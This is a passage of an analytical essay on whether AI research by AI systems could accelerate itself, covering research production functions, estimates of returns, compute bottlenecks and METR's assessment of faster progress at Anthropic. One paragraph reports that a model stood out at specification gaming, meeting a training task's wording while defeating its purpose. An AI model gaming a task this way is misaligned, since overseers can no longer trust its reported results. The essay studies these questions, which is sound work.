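Physical limits are another obstacle. Chips need energy and expensive factories, and some transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom. Yudkowsky replies that human brains are far from the limits. Signals in the brain travel at less than a millionth of the speed of light, and he argues that physics would allow minds to think a million times faster. Physical limits will end any explosion, but may do so only far above the human level.

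The last objection is that intelligence grows more slowly than computing power. Thorstad cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues, which found that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. The best chips had 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent.

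This is a good answer to anyone who equates intelligence with hardware, but whether growth is linear depends on the scale. In chess, each extra 400 Elo points multiplies the odds of winning by about ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in odds. Thorstad invites supporters of the hypothesis to name measures of performance that grow exponentially. METR has since published one, the time horizon, but given Lewis's objection, it may not measure intelligence.

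Thorstad also criticises Chalmers's defence of the proportionality thesis. Chalmers argues that a fairly small difference between Alan Turing and an average person meant that Turing could design a computer while the average person could design nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that this is a single example from the early days of computing, when many easy discoveries remained. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing intelligent systems. This second reply is weaker if intelligence means productivity at AI research, because the thesis is then about design ability itself.

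Thorstad concedes that diminishing returns may not prevent research from going a little way beyond current knowledge. His objections are strongest against growth over many orders of magnitude, but a much smaller increase could still take AI well past human ability.

### The argument from computational complexity

Complexity theory studies how computing time grows with a problem's size. For some problems, the time grows so steeply that slightly larger cases become impractical. Some critics conclude that a more powerful AI would achieve only slightly more than people do, and that improving it would soon become too hard.

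The writer Ramez Naam supposes that the difficulty of designing a mind rises with the square of its intelligence. A machine twice as intelligent as the team that built it could then design a mind with an intelligence of only √2, or about 1.41, which is 70% of its own. But by the same rule, the team could not have built the first machine. If the team, with an intelligence of 1, did build a machine of 2 in a year, that machine could build one of 2.8 in the next year, which could build one of 3.4 in the year after. Each machine would be more intelligent than its designer, though the gains would shrink and intelligence would never pass 4.

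Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, adds in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that a machine could at least copy itself, producing a successor 100% as intelligent. In Naam's later version of the argument, intelligence rises by smaller and smaller amounts, but this assumes a fixed amount of computation. An AI that obtained more computers could keep improving for longer.

Branwen also argues that many complexity results concern exact answers in the worst case, which people rarely need. One example is the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities. By 2007 researchers had found a route through 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.05% of the shortest possible. Complexity theory also doesn't account for the speed of the machine, though one machine may run the same method thousands of times faster than another.

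Small advantages can also have large effects. In 2016, the chess program Komodo was rated 476 points above Magnus Carlsen's peak. It would be expected to score about 94% against him in single games and, ignoring draws, to win about 99.8% of five-game matches. Humans have about 113 times as many neurons as cats, and although Branwen suspects that each added neuron brought diminishing returns, humans have transformed the planet.

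These replies refute the claim that complexity theory keeps AI close to the human level, but they do not show that self-improvement would accelerate. AI could far surpass people even if each improvement took longer than the one before.

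## When research by AI systems would speed itself up

Each improvement in AI could take more or less time than the last, depending on how much it helps research and how quickly research gets harder. Economists use a research production function to compare these effects. The function's output is progress in technology, which this section measures by algorithmic efficiency, A. This measure has a clear unit because it is the inverse of the compute needed for a fixed result.

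### The research production function

The function is:

growth rate of A = δ × R^λ × A^−β

R is research input, such as the number of researchers at work, and δ is a constant.

- λ is how much extra input helps. If λ is 0.6, twice as many researchers make progress only about 1.5 times as fast, because some of them duplicate each other's work.
- β is how quickly ideas become harder to find. If β is 0.5, the same researchers make progress only 71% as fast after A has doubled.

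While people do the research, a company has to keep hiring to maintain its pace. If AI systems do all of it on a fixed stock of chips, doubling the software's efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so R rises in proportion to A. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ − β). Growth accelerates if λ is greater than β, or equivalently if r = λ/β is greater than 1.

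| | λ = 0.6, β = 0.5 | λ = 0.4, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| r | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Length of each doubling, compared with the one before | 93% | 107% |
| Time for ten doublings, if the first takes a year | 7.5 years | 13.9 years |

If λ is 0.6, A would become infinite after about 15 years, so the formula must fail before then. But growth would accelerate slowly at first, and the eleventh doubling would still take six months.

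Whether growth accelerates depends on r, but how sharply it accelerates depends on the difference between λ and β. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation from Epoch AI, uses a λ of 0.4 and an r of 1.25, which imply a β of 0.32. Each doubling would then take about 95% as long as the last. With the same λ and an r of 1.07, each would take 98% as long. The doubling time would then halve only after 38 doublings, when efficiency would have grown more than 200-billion-fold, and physical limits might well end the process before that.

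Conversely, progress can be rapid for a long time even if r is below 1. Suppose λ is 0.4 and β is 0.5, and AI suddenly provides ten times as much research input as the human staff did. Progress becomes 2.5 times as fast, then slows by about 7% each time efficiency (A) doubles. It returns to its old pace only after efficiency has risen 10,000-fold. A company that made such gains would transform its products even though its research was slowing throughout.

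### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r from the period when people did nearly all the research. If A and R both grew at steady rates, r is the logarithmic growth rate of A divided by that of R. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates that algorithmic efficiency and research input each roughly tripled every year, which makes r about 1.

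*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) covers several kinds of software, including image recognition programs and SAT solvers, which solve logical puzzles. Its best data came from the chess program Stockfish. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) argues that returns to software research could be high enough for progress to accelerate. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), Ho and Whitfill found that most of their estimates ranged from below 1 to above 1, and warned that their measures of research input and output were poor. The table also includes Tadepalli's estimate from October 2026. The ranges do not all use the same confidence level.

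| Source | Field | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer vision | – | 0.82–2.42 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | – | 0.46–3.67 |
| Erdil and colleagues | SAT solvers | – | 1.28–6.90 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Linear programming | – | 0.25–3.10 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields | – | 1–4 |
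| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Dividing growth rates can overestimate returns. In a young field, researchers find the easy improvements first, so efficiency grows faster than it would later with the same effort. Erdil and colleagues concluded that simple division probably overestimates the returns for chess substantially. Both estimates from 2026 rely on division.

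The estimate of r also depends on which inputs are counted. Tadepalli gets 1.07 by dividing the growth rate of efficiency (0.92, or 2.5-fold a year) by that of staff at leading AI companies (0.86, or about 2.4-fold). But research also uses compute for experiments. If compute makes up half of research input and has grown in line with the world's stock of AI chips, about 3.3-fold a year, r falls to 0.90, which is enough to change the estimate from acceleration to slowdown.

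The numerator is even less certain. Tadepalli combines four measures of efficiency growth. One uses the price of running open models that reach a fixed score on science questions, and gives growth of 3.2-fold a year after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. Another comes from experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained old model designs with and without particular innovations. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. A factor of about 2,700 came from innovations whose benefit depends on the scale of training, and the remaining factor of 2.6, or about 9% a year, was independent of scale. Using that 9% rate alone would make r about 0.1.

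Cunningham and colleagues offer two interpretations of this result. Improvements to algorithms may help only if training runs keep growing, in which case progress would soon stall on a fixed stock of chips. Alternatively, companies may have looked for methods that work at large scale because they expected to have more compute, and would find other methods if they expected no increase. We cannot tell from the historical record which interpretation is right, because compute kept growing throughout.

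### When AI can do only part of the research

The simple formula assumes that AI does all the research. In Tadepalli's model, AI does a growing share of research tasks and people do the rest. At the elasticity of 0.61 that Tadepalli uses, even unlimited AI labour would multiply research output by no more than about six if AI could do only half the tasks. Progress can therefore keep speeding itself up only if AI keeps taking over tasks while the software also becomes more efficient.

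Tadepalli estimates the pace of automation from METR's time horizons. Given how long METR's tasks take people, each doubling of the horizon puts roughly 60% of the remaining human-only work within reach of AI. The resulting measure of returns, which also has to exceed 1, is 3.45, with a 95% interval of 0.60 to 8.22. When Tadepalli drew the uncertain quantities at random 200,000 times, this measure exceeded 1 in 85% of draws, the condition on efficiency held in 56%, and both conditions held in 49%.

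Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an intelligence explosion. The percentage depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs, and knowing the growth rate of efficiency would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome. The automation estimate may also be too high, because METR's tasks are mostly well-specified software work, while AI research includes choosing what to study and judging whether a result is important.

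Cunningham and colleagues use a test that companies could apply to each new model. In past data, the ECI rose by about 6.5 points for each 2.7-fold increase in training compute, and they assume that better algorithms have the same effect. A 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency would therefore add 0.065 points. If r is 1, the loop sustains itself only if those 0.065 points raise research input by another 1%, or about 15% per point.

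Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that the actual figure is 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not established that AI made engineers faster. In 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and research output would rise less than staff productivity because research also needs compute.

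Even so, the 9% estimate is inconclusive. If all of the gain came from the last eight points, the recent rate would be 19% per point, above the 15% threshold. The threshold also depends on r. With Ho and Whitfill's estimate of 1.89 for language models, it would fall to 8%, below the 9% estimate.

Acceleration could also be temporary. Suppose training a model requires two processes that each use 50 units of compute, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Reducing that process's compute to almost zero cuts the total from 100 to about 50, and further work on it gains almost nothing. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes growth spurts, and expect them first where results are easy to check, such as making existing code run faster. An AI might get rapidly better at improving training code without getting much better at other valuable work.

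They also describe a slower loop through the economy. Better AI earns money, which buys more chips and data, which produce better AI. This could continue even if software research on a fixed stock of chips slowed down. But the loop would be limited by how fast data centres can be built, and it could run out of investors, electricity or public consent.

### The compute bottleneck

Researchers test ideas by training models, so a laboratory with millions of AI researchers and few chips might have far more ideas than it could try. How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution between research labour, L, and the compute available for experiments, E. If both count equally and the elasticity is 0.5, research input is:

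R = 2 / (1/L + 1/E)

This is the harmonic mean of the two. The table keeps E at 1 and compares three elasticities.

| Research labour | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| Unlimited | 2 | Unlimited | Unlimited |

At an elasticity of 0.5, unlimited labour would at most double research input. With λ at 0.6, progress would become at most 1.5 times as fast, then slow down as ideas got harder to find. At an elasticity of 1, research input is the square root of labour, so growth would accelerate only if r exceeded 2, rather than 1. At elasticities above 1, r again only has to exceed 1 in the long run.

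*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimated the elasticity from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If a company buys much more compute per employee when compute becomes cheaper relative to wages, compute and employees are easy to substitute for each other. The estimate was 2.58, and compute becomes a bottleneck only at much lower values.

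They then measured compute by the number of experiments it could support at nearly the scale of the company's largest models, and this time the estimate was −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

An invented example shows how the same purchases can support both conclusions. Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, and a company buys 100 times as much per employee. Its response looks very flexible, with an elasticity of 2. But if its largest training run has also grown 100-fold, a near-frontier experiment now costs ten times as much relative to wages. The company still runs as many of these experiments per employee as before, so the elasticity measured in experiments is zero.

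The choice between the two estimates depends on whether small experiments reveal what will work in a large model. Whitfill and Wu give a reason to doubt the first estimate. If raw compute were the right measure, adjusting for the size of training runs should not have changed the result, but the adjustment changed it completely. The second estimate, however, has weaker data. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always one-third of training compute at every company. This amounts to assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments, the quantity they needed to observe, never changed. They had only 27 observations in all.

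Eth and Davidson had already given a general answer to the bottleneck argument, which is that better algorithms have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient too, so AI researchers could run more of them on the same chips. This answer is good if an experiment only has to reach a fixed level of performance, but weaker if experiments have to match the latest models. Whitfill and Wu point out that better algorithms improve the largest training run and the experiments by the same proportion, so the number of near-frontier experiments stays the same.

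AI systems might still ease the compute bottleneck by learning to predict the results of large training runs from smaller ones. If people could extrapolate from experiments a hundredth of the size, and AI systems from experiments a thousandth of the size, the same chips would support ten times as many useful tests. Historical data on human researchers cannot show whether AI systems would achieve this. A laboratory could learn more by giving some teams extra AI labour and others extra compute, then comparing their results.

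### Tests of AI systems as researchers

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues tested whether agents could carry out whole research projects. They gave the agents two questions from unpublished work by human researchers, so the agents could not look up the answers. The agents did all the engineering, but the human researchers rejected both papers. A second model with a different harness failed in the same ways. According to MINT's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026), the test came from CRUX, a Princeton evaluation project whose members recorded their predictions before the runs. Two projects are a small sample, and the researchers may have been hard to please because they had answered the questions themselves. But that experience also helped them notice when an answer missed the point.

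AI agents do better at research when it has a clear score. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* had Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 train a small image classifier to 94% accuracy as quickly as possible on one graphics chip. Fable stood out both at the task and at specification gaming, which means satisfying the wording of a task while defeating its purpose. An automated laboratory would have to detect such tricks to avoid counting them as progress.

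Agents have also done real development work. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports that Sol handled the later stages of Luna's training by itself, from a fairly vague prompt. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) still placed all three GPT-5.6 models below the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison in which Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for 2025 Claude models.

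The evidence is consistent with AI doing most of the engineering while people still choose many of the questions and judge the answers. Gains in coding are therefore larger than gains in research. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day as before AI. Thomas Kwa of METR inferred from this figure, using standard economic assumptions, that coding agents alone had plausibly made individual researchers more than twice as productive.

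These tests measure how much research AI can do at one moment. They don't measure r, which reflects how quickly further research would become harder. A field's r could be above or below 1 regardless of how many of its researchers AI could replace.

### Faster progress at Anthropic

The most direct evidence of a feedback loop comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over eleven weeks, METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal data on models, compute, staffing and AI use. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before.

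Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the rate of the previous 19 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

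Outsiders cannot check the 80%, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could help other AI developers.

A rival explanation is that Anthropic adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did, which fits nostalgebraist's reading of the ECI. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best ECI score across the industry began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, when AI was too weak to have done much of the research. If Anthropic's models went through the same change in late 2025, their scores would also have begun to rise about twice as fast, without any feedback loop. This would also explain why the acceleration shrinks to 1.4 when METR includes other developers, whose earlier scores already reflected the change.

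OpenAI's scores also give some support to this view. Its researchers use AI heavily too, yet METR found no break in the ECI to match the rapid fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss in 2026. But METR has seen internal evidence that outsiders have not, and it allowed for non-AI causes in late 2025. The two explanations can both be true at different times.

dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted METR's published data and found that a single jump in scores when the larger Mythos models arrived, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate, also fits well. On this reading, part of the apparent acceleration came from a bigger type of model and would not repeat. dprkay also mentions hiring, which two of the eleven researchers quoted in METR's report named as an important cause, and doubts that the share of training compute spent on reinforcement learning could double again. If reinforcement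 learning was the main cause, Anthropic's progress should therefore stop accelerating soon. If AI research was, the rate should keep rising as the models improve, unless bottlenecks prevent it.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out what METR's finding would imply if AI were the cause. Models improve through both better algorithms and more compute. If each used to contribute half of the progress and compute kept growing at the old rate, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast for overall progress to be twice as fast. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times. If labour and experiments count equally, with an elasticity of 1, labour would have to increase by the square of this, or four to nine times. Because faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, Cotra guesses that AI must now be speeding up researchers about tenfold.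 Anthropic's staff informally report a factor of 12.

At an elasticity of 0.5 with equal weights, no amount of extra labour could make algorithmic progress twice as fast unless compute for experiments also grew faster than before. So if AI labour has doubled Anthropic's overall progress, experiments must limit progress less than that elasticity implies, or the company must have far more compute for them. Accepting METR's attribution to AI gives some reason to reject the more pessimistic of Whitfill and Wu's two estimates, at least for now.

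Cotra adds that a simple extrapolation, in which the acceleration compounds, leads to superintelligence within a year. But faster progress alone does not show that progress is sustaining its own acceleration, since a single large increase in research input would also double the pace for a while. We can check this roughly using the productivity gains that staff reported, which rose from a factor of 4 in April to 12 by early November. At dprkay's figure of 29 points a year for the recent trend, Anthropic's models gained about 15 points in six months, so productivity rose by about 8% per point. That is close to the earlier 9% and still below the 15% that Cunningham and colleagues estimate is necessary. Self-reports from different months are weak data, and Anthropic's index is not identical to Epoch AI's, but these figures do not show the effect of each point growing.

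Anthropic may nonetheless have passed a threshold in its own safety policy, defined as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, with automation as a plausible cause. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that its models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Cotra reads the review as showing that the threshold has been passed.

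### More efficient software as extra researchers

The condition that r must exceed 1 treats more efficient software as equivalent to more researchers, with no separate term for how intelligent each copy is. It can therefore be used without a scale of intelligence, but it assumes that enough weak researchers can match a strong one, an assumption Tadepalli rejects.

A small change to this assumption can reverse the result. Suppose each doubling of efficiency doubles the number of copies and also makes each one 20% more productive, perhaps because it chooses better experiments. Research input then grows by a factor of 2.4 instead of 2. In the earlier example, with λ at 0.4 and β at 0.5, r was 0.8 and progress slowed down. The more productive copies raise the effective r to about 1.01, so progress accelerates very slightly.

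Estimates of r can also be too high, because many use the compute needed to train a model, while the number of AI researchers depends on the compute needed to run one. If research input rises only 1.7-fold when training efficiency doubles, the example with λ at 0.6 has an effective r of about 0.92, so progress slows down instead of accelerating.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest a way to put the quality of a model and the number of copies running on one scale. Studies of the trade-off between training and running costs imply that one extra ECI point is equivalent to about 16% to 35% more compute for running the model. At that rate, a laboratory could make up for a model four points weaker by running between 1.8 and 3.3 times as many copies. This may hold for programming problems, where many attempts and an automatic check can replace one good attempt. It is much less likely to hold for choosing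 a research direction, because someone still has to recognise the good suggestion among many.
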